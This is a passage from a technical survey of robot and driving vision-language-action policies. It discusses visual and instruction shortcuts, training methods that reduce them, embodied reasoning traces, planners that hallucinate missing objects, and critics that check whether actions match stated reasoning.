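PSG's advantage over CAG comes almost entirely from handling moved objects better and preserving ordinary performance. The two did about equally well on new requests in LIBERO-CF.

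The gain from 16.6% to 40.8% was measured partly on tasks and starting positions that the researchers had used to choose a and b. On the 280 attempts that used none of those tasks or starting positions, success about doubled, from 13.9% to 28.2%, which is a fairer estimate of the gain. The result also held with different random noise and across values of a from 1 to 8. Both parts of the formula contributed. In a test of 200 attempts, strengthening the image effect alone raised successes from 33 to 52, removing the direct effect alone raised them to 58, and doing both raised them to 84.

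PSG can only amplify a location that the policy has already found. Even with PSG, the policy almost never reached four of the ten objects, including the ketchup and the barbecue sauce. The barbecue sauce's name drew no more attention to the right object than other names did. With PSG, π0 reached the target in 6 of 500 attempts and never succeeded at the task. Distance was also a limit. When the researchers moved targets in another suite by more than 30 cm, the policy reached 50% of them with PSG, but 81% when a push in the true direction replaced the image effect. All of these tests were simulated with one kind of robot arm, and PSG made each decision about 50% slower.

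### Changing the training instead

Guidance corrects each movement without changing the policy's weights. Several groups have instead tried to prevent the shortcuts during training, mostly the scene shortcut.

Lian and colleagues' method, LangForce, is meant to favour actions from which one could work out the instruction. It adds this quantity to the training objective:

log [π(a | v, l) / p(a | v)] = log p(l | a, v) − log p(l | v)

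The left side compares the policy's probability for an action with that of a policy given only the image. It is high when the instruction makes the action much more likely. The version used in training replaces the action with internal tokens that have access only to the image, so they can't contain anything about the instruction that the image doesn't. The added term may therefore help for another reason, such as preserving the model's language ability. The complete method raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark whose scenes differ from the training data, and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa.

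Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, blame the way builders add an untrained "action expert", the part that generates movements, to a trained vision-language model. They argue that it picks up visual shortcuts early and damages the language model as the two train together. Their method first trains the action expert on images and movements alone, with the vision-language model frozen. It then adds layers that read the instruction and trains the expert again. The approach follows Bayes' rule:

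π(a | v, l) ∝ p(a | v) · p(l | v, a)

This resembles the bias product from the 2019 debiasing work, but a robot has to keep its visual prior after training because that prior includes the ability to move and grasp.

Xu and colleagues maintain that training on images and movements alone does not encourage shortcuts. That is doubtful for scenes with a single task, where training without instructions teaches the policy the shortcut of following the scene. Pretraining on large and varied robot data probably reduces this problem. In their controlled comparison on a pick-and-place benchmark, the extra training stage raised success from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar objects, and from 34% to 58% when the surroundings were also unfamiliar.

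The size of the benefit on LIBERO-PRO depends on who measured it. The table shows percent success averaged over the Spatial, Object and Goal suites. RSS trains π0.5 further and also uses guidance.

| Policy | Measured by | Moved objects | New requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Xu and colleagues | 25.0 | 0.7 |
| LangForce | Xu and colleagues | 8.3 | 23.0 |
| APT, language model frozen | Xu and colleagues | 24.7 | 23.0 |
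| APT, language model trained | Xu and colleagues | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| π0.5 | Zhang and colleagues | 31.7 | 29.6 |
| APT, language model frozen | Zhang and colleagues | 18.8 | 30.9 |
| RSS | Zhang and colleagues | 46.1 | 37.1 |
| π0.5 with PSG | Zhang and colleagues | 44.7 | 34.3 |

Xu and colleagues report that LangForce did far better than π0.5 on new requests and far worse on moved objects. They suggest that tying actions closely to language suppressed the visual information needed to adapt to a new layout. Training meant to reduce the scene shortcut may therefore have encouraged the instruction shortcut. But the two policies use different underlying models, so the training objective may not be the cause.

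The two groups report fairly similar results for APT with a frozen language model, but very different results for π0.5 on new requests (0.7% and 29.6%). If the higher figure is right, APT was barely better than π0.5 on new requests and worse on moved objects. Until someone explains the difference, APT's own comparison on the pick-and-place benchmark is better evidence for its extra training stage than its lead over π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO.

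*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) introduces task scrubbing, which applies the adversary of Ramakrishnan and colleagues to the image instead of the question. A small classifier is trained to predict the task from the average of the visual tokens, and the visual part of the policy is trained to make that prediction harder.

The researchers trained policies on two LIBERO tasks, each seen from a different camera angle, and then swapped the angles. The table shows results with the swapped angles, except for the last column, which shows results with the original angles. Each result is a percentage averaged over three runs.

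| Policy | Did the task that matched the angle | Did the requested task | Success with familiar angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 99 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 100 → 28 | 0 → 28 | 66 → 45 |
| MiniVLA | 100 → 0 | 0 → 26 | 50 → 44 |
| SmolVLA | 0 → 0 | 10 → 73 | 62 → 74 |

This test avoids the main weakness of VQA-CP, because a policy that had merely learned to do the opposite of what the angle suggested would have failed with the familiar angles. It shares another weakness with VQA-CP, because Gerigk and colleagues chose the adversary's strength partly based on success with the swapped angles. For π0.5, the method failed in one of the three runs.

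They also tried the method on a real robot with two versions of SmolVLA, using the scrubbing strengths already chosen in simulation. In training, the colour of a cup and a towel in the background revealed the task. When these cues pointed to the wrong task, one version followed them in every attempt before scrubbing and followed the instruction in every attempt afterwards. This result comes from one training run with 40 attempts, but the change is large.

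It is unclear why scrubbing works. After training, a new classifier could still identify the task from the visual tokens, so scrubbing had not erased the cue. Gerigk and colleagues believe that the adversary keeps changing how the cue appears during training, which makes the instruction more reliable than the cue. Penalising attention to the image worked much less well for π0, which still followed the camera angle in 68% of attempts. A control in the spirit of Shrestha and colleagues would train the adversary on shuffled task labels. If that worked just as well, any disturbance of the visual tokens would be enough. SmolVLA's improvement also needs another explanation, because the model had not been following the camera angle before scrubbing.

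These results show that a model's shortcut can change from one set of tests to another. π0 followed the visual cue in nearly every attempt in these tests, but followed the instruction in nearly every attempt in the LIBERO-PRO tests. SmolVLA ignored the camera angle in these tests but mostly followed the scene in LIBERO-PRO.

Task scrubbing has not been tested in the way that revealed the instruction shortcut. In its experiments, each instruction kept its usual destination, such as the mat on the left, so a policy that memorised a place for each instruction would still succeed. Moving the mats as well as swapping the cues would show whether the policy locates the correct mat or just goes to a memorised position.

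Lian and colleagues recommend collecting demonstrations in which the same scene allows several tasks, and a small experiment in *When Vision Overrides Language* suggests that even a few may help. The researchers trained π0.5 on a real robot with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and zero, one or two demonstrations of each of two other tasks, which made H(L|V) 0, 0.53 or 0.82 bits. On four of the rarer tasks, the robot succeeded in 3, 8 and 22 of 40 attempts, respectively, and CAG raised those counts to 8, 20 and 30. Some of the gain from the extra demonstrations must come from practising the movements. To discourage the instruction shortcut as well, the demonstrations would have to show each named object in many different places.

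## Robots and driving models that reason before they act

Some robot and driving policies write a plan or a description of the scene before they move, which researchers call embodied chain of thought. Many policies without written reasoning reach for the place where a cup usually is, and a robot that first writes down where the cup is might avoid this. But the text helps only if it matches the scene and the movement follows it, and either condition can fail without the other.

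### Writing the scene down first

In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the original case for robots that reason before they act. They trained OpenVLA to write about 350 tokens for each movement instead of the usual seven. Each reasoning trace contains a restatement of the task, the steps of a plan, the current step, a direction such as "move left", the gripper's position in the image and a box around every object. To create the training data, they used vision models and Gemini 1.0 to add these traces automatically to 60,000 existing demonstrations.

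The table shows success rates on a real robot arm, in percent, over 314 trials per policy. Many of the tasks involved unfamiliar objects or instructions.

| Policy | Familiar camera view | New camera view |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, no trace | 44 | 30 |
| OpenVLA, plan only | 48 | 48 |
| OpenVLA, full trace | 66 | 64 |
| RT-2-X, no trace (55 billion parameters) | 47 | 48 |

The full trace raised OpenVLA's success by an average of 28 points without any new robot data. With the familiar camera, the plan alone added only four points, so most of the gain came from the parts of the trace about directions and positions.

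Some of this gain may come from training on the traces, because the boxes gave the policy extra training in finding objects. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) builds on that possibility by leaving the reasoning out of some training examples, so that the trained policy can act without writing out its reasoning. According to *VLA-Δ* (2026), a newer policy called ZR-0 can also skip its reasoning once deployed.

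However, the trace did influence the movements. On three of the hardest tasks, the policy succeeded only 32% of the time without help. A person was then allowed to interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the trace to match, and the robot continued from the new version. Zawalski and colleagues report that this raised success by 48%, and that policies without traces gained less from the same help. In one failure without human help, the trace labelled a hammer as a screwdriver and the arm reached for the hammer.

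Google DeepMind adopted the approach in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). An orchestrator model turns a request to pack for London into instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". A VLA then writes smaller steps, such as moving the gripper to the left, before it moves. The same VLA made clearly more progress on multi-step tasks with this thinking switched on. The developers also say the traces let people predict what the robot will do next, but their evidence for this is qualitative.

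The separate reasoning models in this line now orchestrate VLAs, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026). Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, emphasise its tool use and coordination of several robots. The newest VLA followed in November, when Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety. With this division of labour, a VLA that relies on shortcuts can still fail to carry out a correct plan.

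### Reasoning before or after the action

At the Chinese car maker Li Auto, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, compared two orders of writing. Let v be the image, p the prompt, r the trace and d the decision. A model that thinks and then acts uses the factorisation

p(r, d | v, p) = p(r | v, p) · p(d | r, v, p)

A model that decides and then explains uses

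p(d, r | v, p) = p(d | v, p) · p(r | d, v, p)

Generating the reasoning before the decision and generating it after are both exact ways of splitting the same joint probability, so an ideal model that sampled its output would make each decision equally often in either order. If a real model does better in one order, it has learned that order's probabilities better.

The researchers used two driving tasks. In the first, the model reads signs in an underground car park and chooses a direction. They scored its choices by F1, which combines precision and recall. In the second, the model plots five waypoints towards a target such as a parked car, and the score is the average distance in metres from the correct path. The table shows results for one 7-billion-parameter model after three stages of training, with and without a reasoning trace before the decision.

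| Training so far | F1, no trace | F1, trace | Path error, no trace | Path error, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic alignment of vision and language | 63.73 | 68.89 | 2.23 | 1.95 |
| General driving data | 70.40 | 69.13 | 1.75 | 1.87 |
| Detailed data on signs and markings | 73.49 | 72.14 | 1.82 | 1.83 |

Reasoning helped the weakest version and slightly hurt the two stronger ones. F1 varied by almost ten points between versions without a reasoning trace, but by only three with one. We would expect this if the decision mostly follows the trace and the quality of the traces changes little. For example, a trace that is right 70% of the time would help a model that is right 64% of the time without it, and hurt one that is right 74% of the time. The stronger versions had more training on driving, so the result doesn't show what would happen in a larger model.

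### Putting a wrong trace in the model's context

Lin and colleagues tested whether the decision follows the trace by replacing every navigation trace with the same text, which described a right-turn exit sign and ended with the decision to turn right. They left the images and the model's weights unchanged, and F1 fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. In a second test, they kept the model's own description of the scene and reversed only the direction it had chosen, and F1 fell to 16.80%.

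The second test seems to suggest that the model simply copies words, although they argue that it rules this out. In their example, the altered trace still mentions a left-turn sign and then concludes "turn right". The model failed exactly as it would if it had copied the last stated direction, while a model that followed the reasoning might have noticed the contradiction.

The waypoints were much less sensitive to the trace. Average path error rose from 1.83 to 2.00 metres with a fixed wrong trace and to 1.88 metres with reversed directions, although not every path trace contained a direction to reverse. A phrase such as "steer right" doesn't specify five waypoints, so the model still has to get most of the geometry from the image.

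The researchers also measured how much the image and the trace each contribute to the correct decision d:

c(v) = log p(d | v, p) − log p(d | black image, p)

c(r) = log p(d | v, p, r) − log p(d | v, p, padding)

The padding is meaningless text of the same length as the trace. If the image raises the probability of the correct turn from 0.3 to 0.6, c(v) is log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. The table shows the most heavily trained version's results on the navigation task.

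| Order in training | Order in test | F1 | c(v) | c(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | No trace | 73.49 | – | – |
| Think, then act | Think, then act | 72.14 | 0.25 | 1.81 |
| Decide, then explain | Decide, then explain | 74.50 | 1.27 | 0 |
| Half of each | Think, then act | 71.71 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Half of each | Decide, then explain | 74.04 | 1.85 | 0 |

Deciding before explaining gave the best score, one point above the model trained without traces. The explanation comes too late to affect the decision, so the gain must come from training on traces.

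Lin and colleagues caution that the two orders differ in training as well as at test time, so comparing the second and third rows doesn't isolate the effect of the order. The last two rows are a better comparison because they test the same weights in both orders, and deciding first still does better by 2.3 points. But the trace had far less influence in the fourth row than in the second, and accuracy was no better, so the harm from reasoning first isn't simply proportional to how much the trace influences the decision.

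The visual measure, c(v), is harder to interpret because a reasoning trace written from the real image already contains some of what the model saw. If the researchers left that trace in place when they blacked out the image, c(v) would be low even for a model that had read the signs carefully. When the model decides before it reasons, c(r) is zero by construction.

They also report that deciding first raised the image's share of attention from 18% to 30%, but much of that increase arose because the model had written less text to attend to. If only attention to the image and prompt is counted, the image's share rose from 34% to 39%. In the model trained on both orders, this share was 39% when it reasoned first and 38% when it decided first.

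Better traces removed most of the disadvantage of reasoning first. The researchers generated shorter traces that kept only the relevant signs, and their published example also leaves out the line that stated the decision. Reasoning first with these traces scored 73.85% on navigation and reduced the path error to 1.74 metres, compared with 1.80 metres for deciding first with the original traces. The advice to decide first may therefore depend on how good the traces are.

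On the 90 simulated tasks of LIBERO-90, OpenVLA succeeded 67.1% of the time when it reasoned first and 69.2% when it acted first. Each figure comes from about 900 attempts, so chance could explain the difference. A published version without reasoning traces scored 62.0%, which suggests that the traces helped in either order.

Acting first is faster. The driving traces average 130 tokens and the navigation decisions only three, so a car that decides first doesn't have to wait for the explanation. But then nobody can correct the decision by editing the text, as people did for the robot that misjudged the cup.

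Another response is to reason in numerical vectors instead of words. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue that one written step, such as "first complete subtask 1", covers too many movements to guide the next movement. Their policy produces vectors, and training rewards those from which a second copy of the model can also predict the right movements. On LIBERO-PRO, its average success rate was 39.3% with moved objects, against 26.8% for π0.5, and 37.1% with new requests, against 24.8%. The gains are encouraging because policies most often follow a memorised scene or place on these tests, but people can't read the vectors to check whether they describe the scene.

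### Plans for objects that aren't there

If the action follows the trace, errors in the trace carry over to the action. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh et al., 2025) studied one source of such errors in planners that receive the scene as text. Each planner gets a household task and a list of the objects present and their states, and must write the goals the robot should achieve. The researchers changed either the task or the list so that the two no longer matched, producing 2,574 prompts in two simulated environments.

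If a planner is asked to load a washing machine but the list of objects contains only a table, a cupboard and a plate, it should not write a plan. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its trace that the machine was missing, but included it anyway on the grounds that "it's implied because the task involves loading clothes into it."

This error closely resembles the language prior in visual question answering, with a list of objects in place of the photograph and a task in place of the question. A planner that relies on P(objects | task) adds a washing machine because laundry usually needs one, whatever the list contains. Because the scene is already described in words, the error can't come from poor vision, and the model fails to use evidence it was given.

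The study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without thinking. The table shows how often, in percent, the planner's goals in the VirtualHome environment included an object missing from the list. For synonyms, it shows how often the planner went back to an object's original name.

| Change | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Task mentions an irrelevant missing object | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| List uses synonyms for the objects | 20.0 | 7.8 |
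| List lacks an object the task needs | 39.0 | 50.9 |
| List lacks every object the task needs | 47.1 | 61.9 |

Thinking helped the model ignore distractions and match synonyms, but made it more likely to invent things the task required. The same ability to fill gaps could explain both results, since it helps the model recognize that a "washer" is a washing machine but can also lead it to assume that an unlisted one must exist. In the second environment, which has simpler tasks, the last row's figures were zero without thinking and 5.5% with it.

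These rates probably overstate how often a planner mistakes a missing object for an available one. The models had to translate a task into a fixed format, and some may have translated the words "washing machine" without checking whether the robot could find one. Most of the models are also old now. But feedback didn't fully solve the problem. Chakraborty and colleagues told Qwen-14B which objects were missing and asked it to try again. When everything needed was absent, it still included missing objects 42% of the time, down from 71%.

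Even when planners didn't invent objects, their plans weren't always sensible. When there was no washing machine, one planner turned on the shower instead. When all the necessary objects were missing, only 43% of the Gemini 2.5 Flash responses that invented nothing correctly gave no plan.

### Correct plans that the robot doesn't carry out

A reasoning trace can also be correct without affecting what the robot does. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained π0 to write the full plan, the steps already completed and the next step before moving. On ten familiar LIBERO tasks, the plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements. In one case, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm picked up the cream cheese.

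Their method, called SEAL, checks the movement against the plan before the robot executes it:

1. The policy samples ten possible sequences of movements for the next step.
2. A simulator predicts the result of each sequence.
3. GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the written step and judges whether the step would be complete.
4. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

SEAL succeeded on 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar skills, it beat earlier methods by up to 15%. With a new background and camera angle, it succeeded 45% of the time, more than 17 points above the next-best method. The policy needed no further training, so at least some of the right movements were already among the policy's samples.

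The simulator made the test easier than real use would be, because it gave the checker a nearly exact preview of every attempt. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, whose predictions could be wrong. It is also unclear how much the written plan contributes. Choosing a successful attempt from ten should help any policy, so a useful control would have GPT-4o judge the same previews against the original instruction alone. SEAL also does not check the plan itself, so if the plan names the wrong object, the check will favour movements towards that object.

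### Training a critic to judge every link

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tried to address both kinds of failure through training. They began with Alpamayo, an NVIDIA driving model that reasons before it plots a path. For 200 scenes, an annotator compared the model's reasoning traces from before and after reinforcement learning. Training often brought the path closer to the expert's even when the trace stayed the same or got worse, so a reward for good driving doesn't reliably produce accurate reasoning.

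They then trained their own planner, whose trace has three parts: a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre such as "yield" or "turn right". Waypoints follow the trace. A critic called Pinocchio checks five links:

- the image and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the waypoints
- the justification and the waypoints

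The last check is there to catch a path that matches the stated manoeuvre but not the reason for it.

Pinocchio is a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that learned from labels by Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 100 traces, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. Pinocchio then reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on held-out labels. Its output c is the probability that a link is consistent, and the planner's reward is

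reward = −trajectory error + Σ log c(link) + reward for correct format

If all five links have a probability of 0.9, the middle term is −0.53. If one of them drops to 0.1, the term falls to −2.72, so one weak link lowers it sharply even when the other four are strong.

The researchers trained the planner with GRPO on about 100,000 driving scenes from the United States. All the baselines started from the same imitation-trained model. One used only the trajectory reward, and another used a vision-language model to reward traces that resembled the expert's reasoning. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, with consistency in percent.

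| Training | Trajectory error | Description fits image | Waypoints fit manoeuvre | All five links hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 48.0 | 60.1 | 27.7 |
| Trajectory reward | 4.17 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 43.4 |
| Comparison with expert reasoning | 4.28 | 76.9 | 78.3 | 57.5 |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 | 69.2 | 82.5 | 61.4 |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent planner overall, but its trajectory error was about 4% higher than that of a planner trained for trajectories alone. It was more consistent than the expert-reasoning baseline because its reasoning traces agreed better with its waypoints. The baseline's descriptions fitted the image better, perhaps because the expert's reasoning provided a correct account of the scene to compare them with. The test may favour Pinocchio, because Gemini both judged the results and supplied the critic's training labels.

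Reinforcement learning on trajectories alone raised overall consistency by 16 points but hardly improved the descriptions. Similarly, in image questions and games, training for success improved behaviour much more than perception.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't prove that the trace caused the action, since a planner could choose its path separately and write a matching explanation. They define a stricter standard, in which the image can affect the action only through the trace. Changing the manoeuvre in the trace to "turn right" would then have to produce a right turn, whatever the camera showed.

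Li Auto's navigation model came close to depending strictly on its trace, and when the trace was wrong, the model was nearly always wrong too. Strict dependence is therefore a poor goal unless the trace is reliably grounded. Even then, a trace such as "turn right" doesn't contain enough detail to steer by. A safer planner would use its trace but let clear visual evidence overrule it.

### Fires and cyclists added to the road

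The researchers also tested whether consistent reasoning helps with rare events. They used Gemini to add a hazard to 66 of the German scenes, such as a fire, a falling cyclist or a vehicle on the wrong side of the road. Gemini then judged whether the trace and the waypoints were each appropriate to the hazard, and whether the planner recognised the hazard and changed its path because of it. The table gives percentages.

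| Planner | Trace responded | Waypoints responded | Both, and for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory reward | 16.7 | 24.2 | 4.5 |
| Comparison with expert reasoning | 9.1 | 21.2 | 4.5 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, 10 billion parameters | 16.9 | 15.4 | 4.6 |
| Pinocchio | 18.2 | 31.8 | 7.6 |

Foutter and colleagues describe their planner as 1.6 times as responsive as Alpamayo, based on rates of 7.6% and 4.6%. With 66 scenes, that is five successes against three, a difference that could easily be chance. The waypoints provide somewhat better evidence, with 21 appropriate responses from their planner, 16 from the planner trained only on trajectories, and 10 from Alpamayo.

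The joint score is also little higher than coincidence would produce. If Pinocchio's planner responded in its trace 18.2% of the time and in its waypoints 31.8% of the time, independently, both would respond in about four of the 66 scenes, and the actual number was five. The traces and paths may be more closely connected than that, since the researchers also required the right reason, but the test is too small to show it.

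Some individual failures are clearer. When a cyclist appeared in the road, the planner trained only on trajectories wrote that it should slow down, then plotted a path that sped up. Alpamayo planned to yield but steered without braking. Both had detected the cyclist and stated the right response, so better vision alone would not have corrected either path. The test didn't drive a real or simulated car along these paths, so it can't show whether the planners would have corrected themselves when the next image showed the cyclist closer.
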